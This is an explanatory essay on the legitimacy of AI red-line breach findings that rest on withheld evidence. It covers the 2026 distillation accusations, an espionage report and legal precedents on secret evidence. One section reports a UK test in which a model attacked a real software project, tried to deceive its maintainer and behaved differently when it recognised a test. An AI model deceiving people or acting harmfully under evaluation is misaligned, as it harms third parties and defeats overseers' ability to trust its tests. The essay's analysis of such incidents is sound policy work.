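# Whether findings that an AI red line was crossed can be legitimate when the evidence is not disclosed

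## What is an AI breach finding, and why would its evidence be withheld?

Scientists, former heads of government and some AI companies have called for international red lines on artificial intelligence. An AI red line is a rule, agreed between states, on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for, which no state or developer may cross. If states adopt red lines, someone will eventually have to issue a breach finding, a formal statement that a named party crossed one. Courts, arms inspectors and intelligence agencies have long had to defend comparable conclusions while keeping some of the evidence secret. With AI, there is the added problem that disclosing evidence of a system's dangers can itself cause harm.

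A prominent statement of the idea is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. Its organisers distinguish limits on uses, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, from limits on behaviours, such as a ban on deploying systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction. The campaign offers these as examples without endorsing them and leaves the exact wording to scientists and diplomats. The distinction affects what kind of proof is available. Outsiders mostly rely on spies and defectors to learn whether a state has given software a role in launching missiles, but anyone with access to a model can test what it does in conversation.

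### An invented case

Suppose a group of states has agreed not to deploy AI models that give working help with chemical or biological weapons. A government laboratory in one of these states tests a model from another. The testers pose as a novice, ask how to make a chemical agent, report that one step has failed and ask what went wrong. The model identifies the fault and gives a correction that works. Based on the transcript of this conversation, the laboratory's government declares that the other state has breached the agreement.

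Whether the model crossed the line depends largely on the word "working". Textbooks describe some of this chemistry in outline, and a model that only repeats them has arguably crossed no line. A specialist therefore has to read the passages where the model went beyond the textbooks and check whether they are correct. The accused state may also say that the testers forged the transcript, or that they ran an altered copy of the model with the safeguards removed. It may claim that the advice is wrong or available in any library, or that this version was never "deployed" because it never left the developer's premises. Nobody can settle any of these points without examining the transcript or how the testers obtained it.

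The accuser is the state or company that alleges a breach, in this case the government that ran the test. Accusers usually have a stake in the outcome. A government may want a rival's model off the market, and a company may be accusing its competitor. The adjudicator is the court, panel or agency that decides whether the allegation is proved. When an accuser announces a breach on its own authority, it also acts as the adjudicator, and nobody independent reads the transcript. A separate adjudicator might still keep the transcript secret after reading it, but outsiders would no longer depend only on the word of a party that gains from a finding of a breach.

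### Who has to be convinced

The accused state is the first audience for a breach finding. It may be able to learn the truth before anyone else by putting the same questions to its own model and searching its developer's records, but only if someone tells it roughly what the testers asked. Other states can learn very little from its public denial, because a guilty state and an innocent one would both deny the charge.

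Third parties are the states that are neither accuser nor accused and must decide whether to back the finding, perhaps by barring the model or joining sanctions. Only a few have laboratories and intelligence services that could repeat the test. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Undisclosed evidence is evidence that supports a finding but that somebody withholds, wholly or in part, from the accused, other states or the public. It has the opposite effect, because the accuser shares the transcript with the third parties it trusts and asks the rest to take its word.

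The public sees the least of the evidence, but whether people believe a finding still matters, because a government that penalizes another state over a breach has to defend the penalties at home, and the accused government has to answer to its own public, or at least manage it.

A finding can be legitimate in two senses. It has normative legitimacy if the people who made it reached it in a way that gives others good reason to accept it. It has perceived legitimacy with an audience if that audience believes it deserves acceptance, which political theorists often call sociological legitimacy. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy but not normative legitimacy, which has to be argued on grounds of fairness and reliability.

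The transcript case shows how a panel can try to reach a finding fairly and still not be believed. Suppose the accuser gives the transcript to a panel of chemists and judges from uninvolved states. The panel gives the accused a gist, a summary of the secret allegations specific enough for the accused to answer them. It also appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused but may not discuss that evidence with them. The panel's own chemists repeat the test, and the panel then finds a breach and publishes two paragraphs. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this satisfied equality of arms, the rule that each side must have a fair chance to present its case and answer the other's. But the panel has at least made a serious attempt at procedural justice, the fairness of the way a decision is reached as distinct from its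 result. People in the accused state and in neutral countries, who have seen only the two paragraphs, may still not believe the finding.

If there were no panel, the accuser's president might announce on television that a rival's model is teaching terrorists to make nerve agents, without showing anyone the transcript. If voters at home and in allied countries believed the accusation because they already distrusted the rival, it would have a lot of perceived legitimacy but almost no normative legitimacy. Neither would change if the testers had used a doctored copy of the model.

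A well-founded finding will not move third parties to act if nobody believes it, and a popular but untested finding can lose its support when the transcript leaks. A body's track record is the share of its past findings that later evidence confirmed or refuted. A good record could in principle help well-founded findings be believed, because it gives audiences a reason to trust the body and they may already have noticed it, but a new AI body would start without one.

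### Three reasons to withhold the transcript

The plainest reason to withhold the transcript is that publishing it would spread the capability it proves. It contains a method for making a weapon, along with the correction for a common mistake. Publication would give every reader the help that the red line exists to prevent, whereas the model gave it only to the people who asked. Redaction is less useful here than with an ordinary secret document, because the passages that prove the help was real are the same ones that would help a poisoner. Without them, the transcript proves only that a conversation took place. The main danger is that the public, or any state or group that wants the weapon, would see the transcript. The accused state is a less obvious danger, since the model is already within its reach. But it may not have known what the model could do, and the testers' questions would show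 it how to get the same answers.

Evidence may also be withheld to protect commercial secrets. The transcript may reveal the hidden instructions that a developer gives its model, how its safety filters work, or the testers' questions, which lose much of their value once developers can train their models to answer them. If the accuser is a company, its proof may consist of customer records and detection methods that it doesn't want competitors to see. Accusations in 2026 about distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, brought this problem to public attention, and drafters of possible AI treaties have already proposed rules for confidential information. The harm from disclosure is mostly financial, and the material must often be kept from a rival firm, which may be the accused developer itself.

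A third kind of secrecy protects an intelligence source. In a variation of the case, the developer never released the model to the public, and the accuser has a transcript only because an employee copied it or an intelligence agency broke into the developer's servers. The chemistry may be no more sensitive than before, but the details around it now are. The accused state's security service could use a date, an internal version name or the phrasing of a question to work out which employee had access at the time. The accuser might safely show the text to a chemist in a friendly country, but not to the accused, who has the strongest claim to see it.

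One transcript can be secret for all three reasons, and outsiders usually cannot check which of them applies, or whether any does. An accuser whose transcript contains only textbook chemistry can say it is too sensitive to release, just as an accuser with a damning transcript can. A fair procedure therefore has to give somebody other than the accuser the means to tell whether the secrecy protects the public or hides a weak case.

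### International agreement in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. Existing commitments are piecemeal. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and deliberately avoids regulating particular technologies. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. At a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds of intolerable risk, but each company sets its own.

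The United States and China went a little further in 2026. They held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ slightly: the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". (The American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has AI, because President Trump dislikes the older term.)

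It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans for the two sides to use it to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, appeared on 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi had met again in Shenzhen. A caption in it still described the exchange as scheduled for that month.

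Even a working channel would not by itself produce a breach finding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, which is closer to admitting a breach than to accusing the other side of one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed the rules the negotiators still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report and how fast, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Until they settle the first two, an adjudicator would have no agreed red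 line to judge the transcript against.

The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November may have produced something closer to a red line. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, Xinhua, 2026), is broader and vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention military operations. If the limit is real, a breach would be very hard to prove publicly. The evidence that no human took part in a decision to attack would be inside a military command system, and the accuser would almost certainly have obtained it from an intelligence source.

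Wider agreement looks more distant. At the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. He also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Member states have not yet responded.

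No treaty body exists that could make a breach finding about AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* acknowledges that there is no single global authority, and proposes an impartial inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Both precedents show how to separate the accuser from the adjudicator, but they are less useful as guides to evidence. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile and publish the figure without teaching anyone to make the contents. A stockpile also changes slowly, whereas a developer can alter a model between the test and the inspection, after which the test transcript may be the only proof of what the model did. For now, a government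 or company that believes it holds such a transcript can raise the matter privately with the other side, or announce the breach itself and leave each audience to decide whether to believe it.

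## How have AI accusations based on withheld evidence been received?

Several accusers have already published their conclusions but withheld the evidence. The longest such dispute concerns distillation. During 2026 an American AI company and then the US government accused Chinese developers, in growing detail, of distilling American models. The Chinese government rejected the charge. No AI red line forbids distillation, and no independent adjudicator examined the records, so none of these accusations was a breach finding. But they show how a rival government, the accused companies and outside experts respond to conclusions they can't check, and whether adding detail helps.

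Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is ordinary practice in the AI industry. Developers distill their own large models into small, cheap ones, and academics distill other people's models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distilled American systems on a huge scale, without permission and through fraudulent accounts.

### Anthropic's report of February 2026

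In 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to US lawmakers in February 2026, according to Newsday.

On 23 February, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It listed the skills each company was after, such as coding and the use of software tools, and claimed "high confidence" in each attribution.

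Anthropic also described the kinds of evidence it had. It said it had compared network addresses and request metadata, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that the timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released no logs or account records and named neither the researchers nor the partners. The one prompt it printed was an approximation.

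Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. The suspect traffic was mixed with requests from unrelated customers, and a full account of how Anthropic recognised the fraudulent accounts would help future distillers avoid detection. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", so most of those who saw more than the public had their own reasons to want the practice stopped.

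The company had a political as well as a commercial stake in the matter, because it supports US export controls on advanced chips. In the same post, it argued that the rapid progress of these Chinese labs did not show that the controls had failed, because the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Even complete logs of a lab's questions to Claude would not prove this dependence, because they can't show how much the lab's own model improved as a result.

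In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open Olmo language models, took Anthropic's counts as given and estimated how much the exchanges would help the Chinese labs. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion, most of it MiniMax's. His own team had used a dataset of 20 billion tokens for one stage of training Olmo 3, so he considered this a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to what the Chinese labs could do. A stronger model's outputs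 are hard to use well and sometimes worsen the model trained on them, and the best models now also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn largely from its own attempts.

Publishing the totals therefore let an outside expert assess how much the charge mattered, though not whether it was true. Lambert also noticed that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the exchanges went through its programming interface, its chat app or its coding assistant, Claude Code. This matters particularly for Moonshot. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three of its researchers in Beijing in April. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, he reports that one of them said the team had switched to writing code with Claude Code. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so this use probably broke its rules too, but using an assistant to write software is different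 from training a model on its answers. Anthropic says distillation can be recognized by its repetition and narrow focus. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell how well Anthropic distinguished distillation from ordinary coding among Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges.

### The White House memo and the charge over Kimi K3

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies in a memo that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, as quoted by PC Gamer. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that he wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

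The memo identified the accused less precisely than Anthropic's post did. Kratsios accused entities "principally based in China" and, according to Even Keel News (2026), named no company. The phrase "has information indicating" also leaves unclear whether the information came from American spies or from companies such as Anthropic. Other governments have had reason to ask about the source of such information since 2003, when the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that Kratsios did promise to share intelligence about the campaigns, but with American AI companies. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander".

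According to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*, a State Department cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The cable told American embassies around the world to draw attention to the alleged theft, so its intended audience was third parties. The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require official assessments of such campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would create powers to sanction them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* described.

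On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American systems on several rankings. Six days later Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of US models and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3. He also wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He hedged about what the chips were for but stated the distillation as fact. As Quartz reported it, the post gave readers no way to check either claim.

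Other officials joined in. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist of invaluable American intellectual property", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". OpenAI had made similar charges in February, but this time its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

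Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The ministry complained that the Americans had no "actual evidence" and no legal basis, and were applying a double standard because many US companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. It supported this counter-charge only with the words "as we understand it", so it too made an accusation without presenting evidence. CSET also noted that the ministry denied the distillation while arguing that everybody does it. The two positions are compatible, but the second makes the first less convincing.

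One of the ministry's arguments, that too little time had passed between the American and Chinese releases, could be checked. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, only five weeks before K3 appeared. Lambert reasoned similarly in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He wrote that a developer mostly uses a stronger model's answers early in the later stages of training, as worked examples for its own model to imitate, and that they help most in fields where the model is weak and just starting out. Because much more work is needed before the result competes with the leading models, he concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he judged that distillation from American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all.

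Lambert is well informed but not neutral. He had visited Moonshot and come away impressed, and he has long argued for the kind of openly released models that a crackdown would threaten. His view has some independent support. According to Colville, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found signs that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model, but not from Fable 5. That would fit Anthropic's charge in February better than Kratsios's in July. The Decoder, however, suggested that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics, next to its high scores elsewhere, could point to distillation.

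These tests are possible because K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot published the trained model for anyone to download. Part of the evidence was therefore public regardless of what the accusers withheld. This evidence can't settle the matter, because Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers without leaving traces that a tester would recognise. Clear traces wouldn't prove covert access either because, as Colville points out, collections of Fable 5's outputs, advertised for distillation, were openly available on the website Hugging Face. Establishing who collected the data still depends on account records that Anthropic and the US government have not released.

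### The joint advisory of September

On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed accusation so far. In a joint advisory, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

For each company, the agencies listed the American models it had allegedly used and the skills it wanted from them. Moonshot's list had 18 models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", which is close to the opposite of Lambert's view. They also called DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of data obtained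 through distillation.

The advisory's conclusions are unusually specific, but two articles that went through it closely, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, report no logs or account records in it. Readers learn that the agencies believe Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3, but not what evidence they have for this.

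It is also unclear how much the agencies found out for themselves. One detail in the advisory, that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post, and the agencies cited industry disclosures elsewhere in the advisory. The advisory independently supports Anthropic's account only if the agencies confirmed it from their own sources rather than mostly repeating it. Readers need to know which they did, and the agencies could probably have told them without revealing any source.

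The agencies were most cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, and "likely" weakens it further. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and offered even awareness as an inference. The Next Web advised readers not to treat the phrase as a stronger claim than it was. CyberScoop, however, reported that the agencies said China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without directing it, which is stronger than the phrase the other outlets quoted. An adjudicator that grades its confidence carefully can expect some of those distinctions to be lost before the finding reaches the public.

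The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). An embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

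Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that Mao did not address any allegation about a particular company. Stan saw this as a diplomatic answer to a technical document, and thought such exchanges "never resolve anything" for that reason. Silence on particulars is not necessarily an admission, because a company with nothing to hide might also have kept quiet. Moonshot would have to open up its training data, which AI developers guard closely, to show that it had not trained on Claude's answers. And if it denied only some of the 18 entries on its list, readers would take the rest as confirmed.

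It is hard to find anyone who changed position because of the advisory. Beijing repeated its earlier answer. Washington was already convinced, and on the day of the advisory Bessent told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models". The researchers' main objection was about how much distillation had contributed to K3, and a longer list of models does not answer it. The added detail did not lead quickly to penalties either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not added any Chinese developer to its Entity List, the trade blacklist Bessent had threatened to use, in response to the distillation allegations.

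The accusation seems to have had more effect on the alleged victims' defences. Anthropic reported further distillation attempts in October and added new safeguards. The agencies had also suggested that AI companies quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect. The Next Web objected that this would penalise users without proof against them, and that ordinary customers caught by mistake would have no way of knowing.

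By November some of the press had stopped treating distillation as an allegation. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, described its use by Chinese developers as broadening. Nine days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the American measures threatened Chinese progress. A slowdown caused by the distillation crackdown alone would be evidence against Lambert, but the US was restricting chips at the same time, and the report's most notable estimate is about computing power. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing access. That is consistent with Kratsios's claim that the company was using chips abroad, but it does not show that the chips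 were banned.

### Terms of use and agreed red lines

In the distillation dispute, unlike in a real breach finding, the two sides disagree about whether the conduct is forbidden as well as whether it happened. The agencies complained that Chinese companies had violated the "terms of use" of American ones, and US officials also called the conduct theft. A company writes its terms of use alone, and no state has agreed to enforce them.

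The rule against distillation is unsettled even among Americans. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs abused their access to American models and thinks stopping them is important. He objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it blames a standard technique for what he would call jailbreaking or abuse. The models' terms of service generally forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs, but he describes this as a grey area that companies have largely not enforced. He also recalls that Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly." The commentator Kevin Xu, whom Colville cites, argues that distillation does not legally count as intellectual property theft in the United States. American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained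 on their work illegally, which made it easy for Beijing to allege a double standard.

Even if Anthropic had published every log and everyone had believed it, a neutral government could still have replied that a breach of an American company's customer terms was none of its business. With an agreed red line, states would already have agreed that the conduct is wrong, even if they still disagreed about what individual words meant, so a third party that believed the evidence would have less excuse for doing nothing. The September advisory's failure to move anyone is therefore weak evidence about how states would receive a detailed finding under a treaty.

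### The espionage report of November 2025

In an earlier case, nobody disputed that the conduct was wrong. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, said that a group had used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Headlines focused on Anthropic's estimate that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

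Security specialists objected more to the missing technical indicators than to the accusation against China. When a security company exposes a hacking campaign, it usually publishes indicators such as the network addresses and file fingerprints that the attackers left behind. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces, which warns possible victims and lets outsiders test the company's account. Anthropic told the affected organisations and the authorities, but named no victims and published no indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who criticised the omission.

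Soon after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate was far lower, and the error concerned what was supposed to be new about the campaign. Readers might have found the first figure implausible, but they had no records they could use to correct it. An honest accuser can make this kind of mistake, and an independent panel with access to the logs would have had a good chance of catching it before publication.

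The complaint about indicators applies only partly to AI red lines. A hacked organisation has its own records, so an accuser can publish a few traces and let others look for matches. In the invented case of the chemistry transcript, no victim's computers hold a matching trace, so other states would have to repeat the test, which would require the dangerous questions.

### The listing of Megaspeed

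The US government can also act on a weaker claim. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres with Nvidia chips, because of a "significant risk" that it would divert chips. The phrase resembles the legal test for the Entity List, which lets officials list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming so.

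A risk is easier to allege than a breach and much harder to rebut. Nvidia had said in 2025 that its inquiry gave it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. Even if every chip was in its rack, the US could still defend listing the company by saying it might move them later. Officials who allege a risk can also disclose less, because they don't have to describe any particular shipment.

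A listing also takes effect whether or not anyone believes the evidence, because suppliers that want to stay within American law have to comply. An AI treaty body would seldom have that power. It would depend on states choosing to bar a model or join sanctions, and they would probably want to know whether the accused had done something or only might do it. If the body used "significant risk" as its standard, it could issue findings more easily, but third parties would have less reason to act on them.

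### A finding the developer accepted

The accused agreed with the finding in only one of these four cases, which involved a test of a model's behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model acted against a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm had resulted.

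The institute also reran the scenario under changed conditions. When the testers told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, it attacked just as often, which suggests that it had not simply taken everything for a simulation. Yet when the testers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

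Anthropic's own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and did not defend the model. Anthropic published this criticism of its own product in the month it filed to sell shares to the public. Because the admission was against the company's interest, it is more convincing than a denial would have been.

Several circumstances made it easier for Anthropic to accept the finding. Anthropic had the model, so it could investigate for itself rather than take the institute's word. The institute was not a competitor and was not asking for sanctions. Its report also embarrassed the institute, which had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it was harder to suspect the institute of inventing the finding. The developer and the testers came from friendly countries and had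 good reason to keep working together.

Much of this would be missing if a government laboratory accused a rival state's developer of crossing an AI red line, though the developer could still examine its own model. Moonshot is in a worse position over distillation. It can search its training data and question its staff, but Anthropic holds the account records that are supposed to prove the charge.

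## What is an accused party entitled to know?

If the dispute over distillation reached a court, Moonshot could ask to see Anthropic's account records, or at least a list of the accounts it had allegedly used. Judges have been deciding for decades how much of such a request to grant when the other side claims secrecy. The most detailed rulings are European and mostly concern suspected terrorists. They don't bind an AI treaty body, but they are among the best guides its drafters have to what an accused party needs to know and what can make up for not knowing it.

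Equality of arms requires that each side be able to answer what the other tells the judge, which normally means seeing what was submitted. Suppose, in the hypothetical case of the chemistry transcript, that the panel tells the accused state only that one of its models helps people make chemical weapons. The state can deny this or describe its safety policies, but neither response will help anyone decide whether the accusation is true. If the panel names the model version and the week of the test, the developer may find that the tested model was an internal build with the safeguards switched off.

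The panel needs to know that as much as the accused does, and it may have no other way to find out. A judge who reads secret evidence without the other side's reply sees a case that no informed person has attacked, which can make weak evidence look strong. (Psychologists have studied whether a fair hearing also makes people readier to accept the result, but the legal argument does not depend on that.)

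Evidence can be kept from the public without being kept from the accused. In *Secret Evidence* (2009), the British law-reform organisation JUSTICE distinguishes hearings in camera, which exclude the press and public, from closed hearings, which also exclude the accused and their lawyers. In a hearing in camera, both sides still see all the evidence. JUSTICE also distinguishes evidence that a court uses against someone without showing it to them from material that one side withholds and the court never uses. Withholding unused material can also be unfair if it would have helped the accused, but the court does not convict anyone on the basis of that material.

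### The minimum in A and Others

After September 2001, Britain detained some foreigners without charge. It suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them because they risked ill-treatment in their own countries. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court whose judges read both "open" evidence, which the detainee also saw, and "closed" evidence, which he and his lawyers did not. Eleven detainees complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) on how much SIAC should have told them.

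The court accepted that Britain faced a public emergency and had good reason to protect its sources on al-Qaeda. It also found no sign of unnecessary secrecy. But because the men faced long and apparently indefinite detention, it held that they were entitled to substantially the same guarantees as defendants in a criminal trial. Even when the government could not disclose everything, each man had to be able to challenge the allegations effectively.

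In practice, this meant giving the accused the gist of the allegations. The judges gave the example of an allegation that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi, or an innocent reason for being there, without learning who had reported him. The procedure was unfair if the open evidence consisted only of general assertions and SIAC relied solely or to a decisive degree on closed evidence.

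Two of the eleven had left Britain before the hearings, so the court applied this test to nine. Five lost because the government had told them about purchases of particular telecommunications equipment, documents linked to named suspects, and the dates and places of meetings. Two won because the government had disclosed little more than an allegation that they belonged to named extremist groups.

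The remaining two, whom the government accused of raising money for terrorism, had seen a good deal of evidence. One knew the case involved large sums passing through his bank account, and the other knew it involved fraud. But the evidence that supposedly connected the money to terrorism was secret, so they could not contest that connection, and they also won. A gist therefore has to cover whatever turns innocent or merely dishonest conduct into the alleged wrongdoing, but the evidence for it can often stay secret.

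British judges soon applied the standard to a company. The Treasury had shut Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, out of the British financial market over alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2010 a High Court judge ruled that the bank must be told enough to instruct its lawyers about the "essential allegations against it", according to vLex's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. The Treasury thought this required too much disclosure, while the special advocates thought the judge's detailed order did not go far enough. When the case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2013, the government persuaded the judges to read a secret judgment from a lower court, but they found nothing in it that could have affected their reasoning.

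### What special advocates can and cannot do

Under the SIAC system, the solicitor-general, a government law officer, appoints a special advocate for each appellant. The advocate and appellant can talk freely until the advocate reads the closed evidence. After that, they need SIAC's permission for any contact. The advocate attends the closed hearings, questions the government's witnesses about the evidence and the need for secrecy, and argues for more disclosure. JUSTICE counted almost 100 appointments between 1997 and 2009, and noted that the government did not know the number.

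Nine of the thirteen special advocates then serving told a parliamentary committee that the ban on communication caused them serious difficulties, and that they could do little in closed hearings without effective instructions. An advocate might learn that the whole case rests on a meeting in Luton one Tuesday. The accused could perhaps say where he was that day, but the advocate can't ask him. In 2011 special advocates also told the government that they had no practical way to call their own evidence.

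The European Court of Human Rights still saw value in special advocates, because they can see material that nobody else on the accused's side can, and can expose weak evidence and needless secrecy in it. But it held that an advocate could not do this usefully unless the accused knew enough to give instructions. So an adjudicator can't appoint a special advocate instead of giving the accused a gist.

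A cleared lawyer can be allowed to stay in touch with the accused even after reading the secret file. An earlier Canadian procedure, which British legislators believed they had used as their model, allowed this. A lawyer who knows the secret could reveal it through the questions he asks, but Canada evidently trusted its lawyers to avoid doing so.

### Kadi and the summary of reasons

A breach finding by an international body would probably take effect through sanctions that individual governments impose. UN terrorism listings work the same way. In October 2001, at the United States' request, a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden, and the EU froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The UN committee then released a summary of its reasons. The European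 Commission sent the summary to Kadi, considered his reply and kept the freeze, and he sued again.

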